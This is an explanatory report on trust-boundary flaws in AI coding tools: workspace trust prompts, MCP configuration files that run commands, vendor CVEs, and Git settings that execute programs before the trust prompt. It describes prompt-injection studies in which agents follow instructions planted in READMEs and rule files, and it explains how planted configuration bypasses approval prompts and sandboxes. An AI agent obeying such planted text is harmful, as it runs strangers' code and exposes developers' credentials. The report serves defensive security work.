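# Trust-boundary failures in AI coding tools and in agents that read local files

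## How coding agents and editors decide what to trust

AI coding tools use a language model to write, change and run software for a developer. They read and edit the files in a project folder and start other programs. Much of the content developers open this way comes from people they have never met, through public repositories, templates, code samples and volunteers' contributions. A trust-boundary failure occurs when a tool lets such content decide something that only the developer should decide, such as which program runs. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists disclosed flaws of this kind in most of the well-known products: Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Zed and Windsurf.

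### Editors, agents and MCP servers

An integrated development environment (IDE) combines a text editor with tools for building, testing and debugging software. An AI-powered IDE adds a language model. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's widely used editor, gained AI features over time, while newer products such as Cursor and Amazon's Kiro had them from the start.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read and write files and run commands on a software project. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, sends it the conversation and carries out the actions specified in the model's text. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates the first AI assistants, which completed lines of code, to 2020–2022, chat assistants to 2022–2024, and agents to the period since. A completed line had no effect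 until the developer accepted it and ran the program, whereas an agent can change the code and run it without the developer doing either step.

Agents often need access to resources outside the project, such as a database or an issue tracker. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application through this protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the AI application the host, and the host runs clients that communicate with the servers. Despite the name, many MCP servers are small programs on the developer's own machine. An MCP configuration file lists these local servers and the command that starts each one. The official specification from the Model Context Protocol project warns that the protocol works through "arbitrary data access and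 code execution paths".

The editor, the agent and the local MCP server usually run with the developer's full permissions, because a program normally inherits all the rights of the user account that starts it. These include access to other projects, saved passwords and the keys to company servers. The agent needs much of this access to install packages and run tests. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* says that local agents run without container isolation and have direct access to system resources. The operating system therefore normally accepts any command from the agent that it would accept from the developer, so the tool has to do most of the checking.

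A trust boundary separates what a program has more reason to trust from what it has less reason to trust, so the program must check data or requests that cross it. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* lists four decisions: whether to trust a workspace, an extension's publisher, an MCP server, and a network destination. The workspace is the project folder that an editor or agent has open, including its hidden settings files.

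### From opening a folder to changing the disk

For example, a developer might want an agent to add a kelvin conversion to a small open-source library that converts temperatures. Everything in the library's folder is harmless. The folder holds source code, tests, a README, an AGENTS.md file with advice for coding agents, a hidden settings folder that names a code formatter, and an MCP configuration file that names a server for looking up documentation.

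Downloading a project does not normally run its files, so the check at this point is the developer's own judgement of where the project came from. In VS Code, trust in a parent folder extends to everything beneath it, so a stranger's project saved there opens with full trust. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* gives the example of keeping code under evaluation in a separate parent folder.

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, the editor should only display the files. VS Code opens such folders in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, extensions and some of the project's settings. It restricts the terminal because a command shell can run scripts from the current folder as soon as it starts.

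The next step is the trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts the folder's contents. Such prompts are older than coding agents. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) describes how the developers first tried a discreet notification and ended up with a large dialog that reappeared for every new folder. The default has since moved back towards the discreet version. A new folder now opens in Restricted Mode under a banner, and the user grants trust when ready. Other vendors still ask at once. With either design, nothing in the folder is supposed to take effect before the user has answered. IBM's *Workspace trust* promises this for its coding tool Bob, which asks before it loads any project-specific configuration. According to Snowflake's *Security*, CoCo Desktop goes further and also blocks the agent's access to files until the user trusts the workspace.

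Once the developer has agreed, start-up programs run. In the temperature library these are the formatter and the documentation server; many projects also need language servers, which analyse code for the editor. The tool should start only the programs that the developer's answer covers, but vendors disagree about how much one answer covers. In VS Code, MCP servers listed by the project can start without a second prompt, according to Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a separate approval prompt for those servers. A single prompt means fewer interruptions, but a developer who trusts a folder to get debugging has then also agreed to every command in the MCP configuration file, perhaps without having opened it.

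Some agent harnesses load AGENTS.md automatically, and the model then uses a tool to read the README, the source code and the tests. The tool should check that each path lies inside the permitted folder. It should also keep the text of the files separate from the developer's own instructions, which is much harder.

The model then requests an action, such as editing a file, by producing a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness checks the request against its rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it to the user. These rules mostly check the wording of a command. VS Code's documentation describes the editor's parsing as "best-effort" and states that a match does not prove the command's effects are safe.

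If the rules require it, a prompt asks the user to approve a single action before the agent carries it out. This works only if the prompt accurately describes the action and the user reads it. Users who approve one command after another pay less attention over a session, a problem that Visual Studio Code lists as approval fatigue. Often no person sees a prompt. Interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now start in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place.

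In the final step, the tool writes the edit to disk. The operating system checks whether the user's account has permission to write to the file, which it nearly always does. The tool should therefore check, immediately before writing, that the file's canonical path (its real location after the system has resolved all links and relative parts) is the one that the rules or the user allowed. A sandbox, a set of limits on a process enforced by something outside the model, can add a barrier. The developer can later review the new kelvin function and undo the edit, but may not be able to reverse a command that has already run or recover data that has already left the machine.

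### Four boundaries

The checks along this path protect four boundaries, and a tool can protect three of them well but fail at the fourth.

One trust boundary runs between project data and programs. Some files in a project folder determine what the computer executes. A setting may hold the path to a linter, a program that looks for errors in code, so anyone who can change the path can choose the program. Tasks, which are stored commands for jobs such as building the project, are copied with the repository. Even inspecting a project can cross this boundary. *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* explains that Snyk's security scanner may call a package manager, such as npm or Maven, to find out what a project depends on. Editors had this problem before agents existed, and Theia IDE, an open-source editor platform, now lists AI tool calls next to tasks and debug sessions among the features that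 can end up running a folder's code.

Another separates files inside the permitted folder from files outside it. A symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another path, can sit inside the folder and lead out of it, so GitLab's tools accept such links only where they point to files inside the repository. Some tools enforce this limit more strictly than others. In Claude Code's manual mode, the file tools ask before they read or write outside the starting folder. Anthropic states that this is a permission prompt, and that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

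Coding agents need a boundary that older editors hardly needed, between the agent's work and the settings that govern the agent. Those settings determine which commands run without approval and which MCP servers start, and they are often stored in the workspace the agent edits. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot in which outside text could lead the agent to turn on automatic approval for itself through an ordinary edit to a settings file. Microsoft patched it in August 2025 by requiring explicit user action. VS Code now has a separate approval step for edits to sensitive files, though Microsoft cautions that commands and other tools may still change those files and that automatic approval modes can bypass the check.

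The last boundary, between text to read and instructions to follow, depends on the model itself.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Indirect prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions that came from a file, web page or tool result rather than from the user. In a chat window the result is a bad answer, but GitHub warns in *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* that in an editor it can expose access tokens and confidential files or run code without the user's explicit consent.

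The weakness comes from the way a model receives its input. Before each step, the harness assembles the maker's instructions, the developer's request, the contents of files and the results of earlier actions, which the model processes as one sequence of tokens (small units of text). Labels may mark where a file begins and ends, but they are tokens too, and the model has to infer from wording and position which parts carry authority. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is no structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. Developers can train a model to rank its sources, with the user above any file, but according to Maloyan and Namiot this reduces attacks without eliminating them. A model that ignored all instructions in project files would be a poor assistant, because some are legitimate and useful, such as "Run the tests before committing" in AGENTS.md.

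Liu and colleagues tested whether mid-2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot would follow hidden instructions in coding rule files. They placed 314 different instructions in these files, gave the agents normal tasks in five codebases, and recorded which commands the agents executed. Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. Rule files favour an attacker because the tools are designed to treat them as guidance, and the tested versions are now old.

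More recently, *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions planted in ordinary READMEs. The researchers added a line to the READMEs of 100 open-source projects telling the agent to run a harmless script, then asked the agent only to explain the code. In the least modular projects, the agent opened the README in 92.1% of sessions and followed the instruction in 47.6% of those, for a success rate of 44.0%. In the most modular projects the success rate was 26.5%, almost entirely because the agent followed the instruction less often. These figures apply to one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in a set-up that let it act without confirmation, and do not carry over to commercial products. They do show that the agent's compliance varied with the project's modularity, which should have no bearing on it.

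The same researchers then added a written security policy to a sample of the projects, telling the agent not to run scripts it found in the repository. Successful attacks fell from 25.7% of sessions to 10.2%. The policy evidently helps, but it is still only one of the texts that influence the agent's behavior, and it did not stop every attack.

### How to read a security bulletin

AWS's security bulletin *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (17 March 2026) describes, in one sentence, a flaw that let attackers run code of their choice when a victim opened a project folder they had prepared. It attributes the flaw to "improper trust boundary enforcement". The flaw affects all versions before 0.8.0, which fixes it. AWS advises users who cannot upgrade to avoid opening untrusted projects in Kiro. It does not name the file involved, the missing check or the person who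 found the flaw.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-4295 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public system that gives each flaw its own number. Its record in the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2026-4295 Detail* (2026), adds that the crafted files bypassed workspace trust protections, which places the failure at the trust prompt. Amazon supplied this description too, so it is not independent confirmation.

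Amazon classified the Kiro flaw as CWE-829, an entry in a catalogue of flaw types called the Common Weakness Enumeration. MITRE's *CWE-829* defines the type as including executable functionality, such as a library, from a source outside the intended sphere of control. In this report's terms, project data became a program. The category also covers a web page that loads a third party's weather widget, so it is too broad to show what went wrong inside Kiro.

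The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Amazon gave the flaw 8.5 under version 4.0, within the "high" band of 7.0 to 8.9. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4295* (2026), a Spanish record of the same flaw, also shows a 7.8 under the older version 3, so scores are comparable only within one version. Each score is based on a vector, a string of abbreviations whose parts Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. The vector for this flaw has the following parts.

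| Part of the vector | Value | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | The attack works through files on the victim's machine |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker has no special defences to overcome |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack needs no unusual conditions |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account on the machine |
| User interaction | Passive | The user only has to open the folder |
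| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system | High | The attacker can read, alter or destroy what is there |
| The same three for subsequent systems | None | The score counts no harm to other systems |

The value "local" is consistent with the CVE description, which refers to a remote attacker, because the attacker can be anywhere but the harmful project has to reach the victim's disk first. The value "none" for subsequent systems should not reassure a developer whose laptop holds the keys to a company's servers.

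The NVD page shows no score from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the database. NIST announced in April 2026 that it would add details only to CVEs that meet certain criteria, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that it would no longer routinely provide its own score where the body that assigned the CVE had already given one. This removes a check on terse bulletins, because under the rule in NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, NIST's analysts assume the worst where a vendor withholds information and give a flaw without any published details a 10.0.

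According to the same page, CVSS does not measure risk. Some records separately include an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of whether anyone is using the flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-4295 (GCVE-0-2026-4295)* (2026) reproduces CISA's entry for the Kiro flaw, which lists exploitation as "none" and is dated 18 March 2026, one day after AWS published the bulletin.

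## Kiro and Amazon Q Developer: projects that ran code when opened

AWS published its bulletin on CVE-2026-4295 on 17 March 2026, three months after the fixed version of Kiro came out. Adaptiva's *Patches for kiro*, a catalogue of software updates, dates that version, 0.8.0, to 19 December 2025. Its release notes, Kiro's *Web Tools, Subagents, Contextual Hooks, and Per-File Code Review*, describe new features and do not mention a security fix. Developers who updated to get web search therefore received the fix without knowing it, and those who put off the update had no public warning until March.

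AWS also left the details of the flaw out of its March bulletin, though vendors often withhold such details only until most users have the fix. The workspace trust bypass in the NVD record could mean that Kiro ran something from the folder before the user answered the trust prompt, in which case the fix was to wait for the answer. Or it could mean that Kiro ran something in a folder the user had declined to trust, in which case the fix was to disable one more feature in such folders. If the trust prompt had worked, AWS should not have needed to warn users against opening untrusted projects.

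### Folder names, a colour theme and planted programs

AWS disclosed four more Kiro flaws of this kind between January and August 2026. It was more open about these, naming the data involved in each and stating, for three of the four, whether the trust prompt gave any protection.

| Flaw | What Kiro ran as code | Fixed in | Did the user first have to trust the folder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-0830 | Commands inside folder names | Kiro IDE 0.6.18 | Not disclosed |
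| CVE-2026-4295 | Project files of an undisclosed kind | Kiro IDE 0.8.0 | No |
| CVE-2026-5429 | The name of a colour theme | Kiro IDE 0.8.140 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-18656 | A Windows program planted in the project | Kiro IDE 1.0.228 | No |
| CVE-2026-18657 | A Windows program planted in the project | Kiro CLI 2.10.0 | No |

The folder-name flaw was in a helper for merge requests, which are proposals to add changes to a project hosted on GitLab. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-0830* (2026), an attacker could put commands into the names of folders in a workspace, and Kiro might run them when a developer opened the workspace. This kind of flaw, called command injection, typically occurs when a program builds a shell command that includes a name found on the disk. The shell treats certain characters as the end of one command and the start of the next, so a name that contains them can add a command.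 The usual fix is to pass the name separately, in a form that the shell does not interpret. AWS did not describe its fix. It also did not say whether the flaw worked in untrusted folders, so developers who opened a suspicious project in an older version and declined to trust it cannot tell from the bulletin whether declining protected them.

Kiro displays its agent panel as a webview, a web page embedded in the editor, and it inserted the colour theme's name into that page without first making it safe. AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) classes this as cross-site scripting, in which a browser treats text as part of the page's code. On a website the damage usually stays within the site, but AWS states that in Kiro a crafted theme name allowed an attacker to execute arbitrary code. The attack worked only if the user had first trusted the workspace. AWS credits Dhiraj Mishra for working with it on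 the disclosure.

In the two Windows flaws, the project contained a real program, which Kiro started in place of the intended one. Developer tools often start other programs, such as the version-control program Git, by their short names, and the operating system searches a series of folders for a match. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, by Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, explains that Windows by default looks in the current folder before the trusted system folders. If the current folder is a stranger's project, a file there with the right name will run instead of the genuine program. A developer tool can prevent this by giving the program's full location. The researchers found the same weakness in several other vendors' tools, and some of those vendors had not committed to a fix by the time of publication.

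AWS's *CVE-2026-18656 & CVE-2026-18657* (2026) covers two flaws that bypassed workspace trust, one in the Kiro editor and one in its command-line tool, Kiro CLI. Opening a project folder in the editor was enough to run code planted there. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-18657* (2026), a planted program could run when a user started Kiro CLI in the folder. AWS's bulletin lists editor versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.212 as affected, but NVD's *CVE-2026-18656 Detail* covers every version before 1.0.228, which is the safer limit to go by. AWS offers no workaround. Edo Maland worked with AWS on the editor flaw, and five researchers whom AWS lists under Compass Security worked with it on the CLI flaw.

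### An MCP configuration file in Amazon Q Developer

Amazon Q Developer is AWS's coding assistant, available as a plugin for VS Code, Eclipse, Visual Studio and the JetBrains editors. All four plugins contain a component called Language Servers for AWS. Before version 1.65.0, this component read an MCP configuration file from the open project and started the servers listed in it. AWS and the security company Wiz disclosed this as CVE-2026-12957 in June 2026.

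A folder name should never contain a command, so a program can treat any command in it as an error, but an MCP configuration file is meant to hold commands. Amazon Q read the file correctly but ran its commands without first asking the developer, who might not have written the file or even known it was there.

Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes a test with a small repository containing a README, a source file and an MCP configuration file. The configuration file listed one server, which the researchers had labelled as a build tool. After a user opened the folder in VS Code and activated Amazon Q, the plugin started the server without asking. The server's command queried AWS for the identity the developer was logged in as, and was set up to send the answer to an outside address. Wiz writes that this captured the developer's active AWS session, but the answer to such a query contains the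 names of an account and a user, not keys. The test showed that a program from the repository could use the developer's live login, and such a program could also have read and sent the keys.

It could do so because the server inherited the developer's environment, a set of named values that one program hands to the programs it starts. Many developers keep passwords and keys there for convenience. Wiz lists the following as typically exposed:

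- AWS access keys and session tokens
- login tokens for other cloud services' command-line tools
- API keys, which give programs access to online services
- the connection to the SSH agent, a program that holds the keys for logging in to other machines

The Hacker News (2026) notes that an attacker's next steps would depend on the developer's permissions. If those were broad enough, the attacker could create a new user in the company's cloud account and keep access after the developer replaced the stolen keys.

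AWS states in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that the attack requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted, while Wiz writes that no workspace trust check prevented execution in untrusted folders. Both may be right, because VS Code restricts extensions in untrusted folders and may have restricted Amazon Q even though the plugin made no check of its own. Wiz does not report whether its test folder was trusted. In either case, neither VS Code nor Amazon Q asked the developer about the MCP server itself.

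Developers have to read a flaw's description to learn whether declining the trust prompt would have helped, because the severity scores don't reliably show it. Amazon gave this flaw, which needed trust, a score of 8.5 and rated the user's part in the attack as passive. It gave the same values to CVE-2026-4295, which needed no trust. The colour theme flaw in Kiro also needed trust, but Lutra Security's *Kiro IDE Webview Cross-Site Scripting via Workspace Color Theme* (2026) shows a score of 7.1, with the user's part rated as active. Amazon seems to have counted the click on the trust prompt for the colour theme flaw but not for this one.

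Wiz discovered the flaw on 17 April 2026 and reported it on 20 April. Amazon acknowledged the report the same day and released a fix on 12 May. Amazon published the bulletin on 23 June, and Wiz published its own account on 26 June. AWS recommends version 1.69.0 of the component, which also fixes CVE-2026-12958, a missing check on symbolic links. The component normally updates itself when the developer reloads the editor, unless the company's network blocks the download. The Hacker News reported no known public exploitation.

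Amazon Q now warns the developer about an untrusted MCP server and lets them read the command and reject it, which fixes the lack of consent. Wiz also identified a second cause, that the server inherited the full environment, and argued that a tool should give each program only the values it needs. Neither Wiz nor AWS reports that this has changed, so a developer who approves a harmful server by mistake may expose the same credentials as before.

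### What trusting a folder permits

With this fix, Amazon separated the decision to trust a folder from the decision to start its MCP servers. In Zed, a code editor with built-in AI features, trusting a folder enables the project's settings, tasks, language servers and MCP servers together. Cursor turns workspace trust off by default, so it doesn't ask developers whether they trust the folder as a whole. Instead, they approve each MCP connection and then, unless an exception applies, each use of its tools. Cursor's restricted mode disables its AI features, and the company advises developers to open untrusted repositories in a basic text editor.

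In 2025, Anthropic had to decide what users approve when they answer "yes" to Claude Code's trust prompt. Claude Code lets a project define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as at the start of a session or after each edit. A team might use one to format code. The hooks are in a settings file inside the repository, so anyone who can change the repository can add one. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) tried a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. When they chose "Yes, proceed" at the trust prompt, the calculator opened immediately. They had expected a further question, partly because the prompt mentioned running files "with your permission" and partly because Claude Code asked before running ordinary shell commands.

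Anthropic treated this as a problem of wording. Its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), states that the warning did not properly explain that Claude Code could then execute files in the folder "without additional confirmation". Version 1.0.87 corrected the text. The advisory does not mention a new approval step for hooks, so the fix changed only how the permission was described. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought the new warning would make it much harder to talk someone into opening a malicious project. They also reported that Anthropic was planning finer controls.

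A better warning helps only if the user sees it before anything runs. Claude Code has settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance, so that team members don't have to approve the same servers one by one. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that the repository could also contain these settings, which meant a project could come with its own servers already approved. When they started Claude Code in a test project set up this way, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before they could answer it. Anthropic describes this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, as a bug in the implementation of the trust dialog (text reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536*, 2025). The researchers reported it on 3 September 2025, and by 22 September Anthropic had changed Claude Code so that these servers don't start until the user approves them, whatever the repository's settings.

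The same researchers then found a project setting that could redirect Claude Code's network traffic, including the user's API key, to an attacker before the user answered the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by delaying all such requests until the user agrees. Several tools had a related problem in which Git settings ran programs before the trust prompt.

These repairs to Claude Code stopped specific actions that ran before the user answered the trust prompt, but they did little to limit what a project could do afterwards. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) tested what projects could still do after that point in August 2026. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a project's MCP servers started once the user had trusted the folder, before the user typed any request and without involving the model or showing an approval prompt. Hooks were better protected,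 because Codex showed the user the exact definition of each new or changed hook and skipped it until the user had reviewed it. A hostile project could therefore use an MCP server to do what it could no longer do silently with a hook.

Datadog's researchers also got a program from a repository to run while Claude Code was starting up, using ordinary project settings rather than a hook, in a folder they had trusted. They argue that no list of dangerous settings can be complete, since any program may interpret the values it receives in its own way. They advise users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials.

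That advice fits what attackers already do. Datadog cites Microsoft's description of the Contagious Interview campaign, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust a project, and VS Code then ran a task stored in it. Because the victims consented and VS Code ran the task as designed, the recruiters did not need a flaw like the ones in Kiro. A job applicant can hardly refuse to open a coding test, and the trust prompt gives no new information to help the applicant decide whether the folder is trustworthy. In another case, three malicious packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project.

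Wiz describes the Amazon Q flaw as one of a series of cases in which tools acted on project files without consent, including a 2020 flaw in VS Code and a 2021 flaw in an npm extension for VS Code. MCP has added another widely used type of file that contains commands.

### Whether consent covers later changes

A project folder changes whenever the developer downloads other people's work. If the developer approved the folder in January, the tool has to treat it in March either as the same approved folder or as a new one. A program has a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw when it checks something and later uses it without noticing that it has changed. The gap between the check and the use is often a fraction of a second, but with folder trust it can last for years.

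Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor asked the user before it first started a project's MCP server, but then remembered the approval under the server's name. An attacker could add a harmless server to a shared repository, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command while keeping the name. Cursor then ran the new command without a prompt each time the colleague opened the project. In their test, the researchers used this to gain remote access to the victim's machine.

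The attacker needs more access here than in the Kiro cases. Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), describes an attacker who modifies "an already trusted MCP configuration file" in a shared repository or on the victim's machine. A stranger with a new project would first have to get the user to approve a configuration. But the flaw worked even against careful developers who had read the original command and correctly judged it harmless.

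Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not specifically mention the problem, so the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, brought the prompt back.

Suppose the temperature library from the previous section has an MCP configuration file, mcp.json, with one entry, which starts a documentation lookup script called docs.py. The tool shows a prompt to approve the file, and the developer approves it. If the tool ties the approval to the file's name, it records that mcp.json is approved. If it ties the approval to the contents, it records a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from everything in the file. If anyone changes a single character, the hash changes. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different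 file with the same hash. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

| What happens | Hash of mcp.json | Approval tied to the name | Approval tied to the hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: the developer opens the project and approves the server | 4f1a | Asks, then records "mcp.json" | Asks, then records "4f1a" |
| Tuesday: a colleague corrects the kelvin function | 4f1a | Starts docs.py | Starts docs.py |
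| Wednesday: an intruder using the colleague's account makes the entry start another program | b93c | Starts the other program without asking | Asks again |
| Thursday: the maintainer restores the old entry | 4f1a | Starts docs.py | Starts docs.py |
| Friday: the intruder leaves mcp.json alone and rewrites docs.py | 4f1a | Starts the rewritten script without asking | Starts the rewritten script without asking |

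On Wednesday, the tool that checks the name misses the change, as Cursor did when it relied on the server's name inside the file. The tool that checks the hash detects the change, and it doesn't interrupt the developer on Tuesday, when only the library's own code has changed. On Friday, the hash-checking tool fails too, because the command is still "start docs.py" and only the script has changed. Datadog found this limit in Codex's hook review, which hashes a hook's definition but not the scripts or programs that the definition refers to.

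Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* proposes a wider check. The tool would hash the configuration files and every file they refer to, then compare the hashes at the start of each session. If anything had changed, it would show the user what changed and who changed it, and wait for the user's approval before starting the affected program. In the example, this would catch the intruder on Friday. But the tool would still have to find every file that docs.py itself loads. A command that downloads a package each time it starts could also run new code without any change to the project's files.

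Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had found that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all kept trusting a folder after its configuration changed. If a developer had already trusted a project, downloading a colleague's changes and starting the agent could run a new command without a prompt. Gemini CLI listed a project's MCP servers when it first asked whether to trust the folder, but it did not ask again if they later changed.

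Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026. None disputed the behavior, but all three closed the reports without treating it as a vulnerability. By Mindgard's account, Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace means trusting the repository's contents as they change, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI said that the user had already trusted the repository, that repeated prompts would cause approval fatigue, and that developers using several tools could face overlapping prompts about the same change. Google classified the behavior as intended.

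Mindgard objects that a person who agrees to trust a folder is looking at the files as they are that day, and that the prompt does not mention future changes by people who may not have joined the project yet. It also considers code review a weak safeguard, because a reviewer can easily miss a one-word change to a configuration file among forty changed files, or may not know that the word determines which program starts. On prompt fatigue, it argues that these files rarely change once a team has set up a project, so most developers would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week.

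The reply about fatigue looks weak because other products do ask users again. Since version 1.3, Cursor has done so after every change, and by August 2026 OpenAI itself required a new review of each changed hook in Codex. Mindgard also cites VS Code's documentation, which says users must confirm their trust in an MCP server after changing its configuration. However, Microsoft's security guidance for the editor allows servers listed by a trusted project to start without a second prompt, so Cursor is the clearer precedent.

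There is a stronger case for the view that trust in a repository has to cover later changes to it. An intruder who can change the MCP configuration file can usually also change the tests and build scripts, which the developer will run sooner or later. Asking the developer to approve the configuration again would not stop that attack, but it would give them a chance to review the changes first. Without a new prompt, the intruder's program runs as soon as the developer starts the agent, which may be the tool they meant to use for that review.

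In the versions of Kiro that Kalendarov and colleagues tested, developers who had trusted a folder got no further alert when the project's editor settings changed, even if Kiro's own agent had changed them. AWS has since added an approval step for the agent's edits to these settings. Neither AWS nor Wiz has said whether the new prompt in Amazon Q Developer appears again when someone changes the command of a server that the developer has already approved.

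## Git settings that ran programs before the trust question

An agent that doesn't read project settings itself can still start a stranger's program if it calls another tool that does read them. Most coding agents call Git, which records the history of a project's files. On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of the security company Manifold Security published eight such flaws, which Manifold named GitSpawn, in seven command-line agents: two in Claude Code and one each in Codex, Cursor, goose, Grok Build, Hermes Agent and Qwen Code. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the project's Git settings contained a command in each case, and the agent's call to Git ran it with the developer's permissions, outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. Four of the eight flaws were still unfixed that day. Manifold also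 found the pattern in other agents, which it did not name.

### How a status check starts a program

Git keeps its records in a hidden folder called .git at the top of the project. This folder also holds a settings file that applies only to this copy of the project. Some settings take a command as their value so that developers can use their own tools, for example to compare two versions of a file.

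Most of the GitSpawn findings involve a setting meant to save time. Git normally finds changed files by checking every file, which is slow in a large project. Since January 2018, developers have been able to name a helper program in this setting that tracks changes, and Git gets the list from that program instead. Git runs whatever command the setting contains, without checking that it is a file monitor.

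Steven's March 2022 security advisory, *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, explains why this setting suits an attacker. A Git hook, such as a script that runs before Git records a change, runs only at a specific point in an operation, and on some systems it must be in a file marked as executable. The file monitor needs no such file, and many everyday operations start it, including checking the project's status.

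Agents make that request in the background. They need to know which branch (line of development) the project is on and which files have changed, so that the harness can include this in the text it gives the model. Suppose a stranger sends a developer the temperature library as a zip archive, with a harmful program named as its file monitor. In an agent with this flaw, the following happens:

1. The developer unpacks the archive and starts the agent in the folder.
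2. The harness asks Git which files have changed.
3. Git reads the project's settings file and finds the name of the helper.
4. Git starts the helper, which has all the developer's permissions.
5. The harness shows the trust prompt.

If the developer now declines to trust the folder, the program has already run.

The harness's own code calls Git without involving the model, so approval prompts and command sandboxes, which cover actions the model requests, do not apply. Rosales wrote that the vulnerability "is not in the model, or in anything new". Claude Code and Hermes Agent ran the command before the user had accepted the trust prompt, Qwen Code before the user had logged in, and Grok Build at the first keystroke. In goose, an open-source agent, the user first had to start the review command, which called Git before it contacted a model, according to the advisory text in Debian's *CVE-2026-72718*.

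### Why a clone is safer than a zip archive

Developers usually get a project by cloning it. Git downloads the files and their history from a server and creates a new .git folder on the developer's machine, with a new settings file. It does not copy the sender's settings or hooks, so Git's documentation treats cloning a stranger's repository and looking through its history as generally safe. Downloading later changes does not copy the settings either.

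Sharing a project by zip archive, shared drive, synced folder or USB stick copies its .git folder, including the settings. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) points out that every demonstration in Manifold's report used a zip archive. Relying on such copies narrows the attack considerably, but developers do receive projects this way from clients and colleagues, and may give them straight to an agent.

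Git's developers have known about the danger for years. One of them, Jeff King (2020), wrote on the project's mailing list that it is "absolutely not safe" to run Git commands in an unpacked archive of an untrusted repository. In a later message, King (2020) recommended cloning the unpacked folder elsewhere on the same machine and working in the clone, which does not include the sender's settings.

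Git has two protections of its own, but neither stops this attack. One is an ownership check. According to Git's documentation, Git does not by default read the settings of a repository that belongs to another user account. But when a developer unpacks an archive, the files normally belong to the developer, so the check passes.

The other protection covers an exception to the rule that clones are safe. A bare repository, the form normally used on servers, contains Git's records without a working copy of the files. Steven showed that an attacker can store one in a subfolder of an ordinary project. Cloning the project copies the bare repository and its settings, and Git applies those settings when someone runs it in that subfolder. Since October 2022, users have been able to set Git to ignore such embedded repositories, but the option is off by default.

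In September 2026 grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* tested this option on a project that arrived with its own .git folder. The planted command ran both with Git's default settings and with the option turned on, but not when the caller blanked the file-monitor setting. The company sells a product that monitors agents, so it has an interest in showing that other protections fall short. However, the test is simple to repeat, and the result follows from the option's purpose.

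### The same flaw in editors, 2021–2022

Code editors had this flaw five years before Manifold's report. In 2021 Steven found that several of them ran Git as soon as a user opened a folder. Thomas Chauchefoin and Paul Gerste of Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, independently found the same thing.

VS Code already had a trust prompt, but its built-in Git extension had opted out of the protection, so a planted program ran while the prompt was still on the screen. Microsoft fixed this in version 1.63.1, in December 2021, by disabling the Git extension until the user trusts the folder. The flaw's public record, CIRCL's *CVE-2021-43891 (GCVE-0-2021-43891)* (2021), lists it as a "Remote Code Execution Vulnerability" without explaining it, so the details here come from the researchers.

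JetBrains made the same fix that month. Visual Studio 2019, Microsoft's larger development tool, warned users about projects downloaded from the web, but still ran Git on the project when Steven clicked "Cancel" at the warning. The developers of GitHub's Atom editor reportedly had no plans to fix the flaw.

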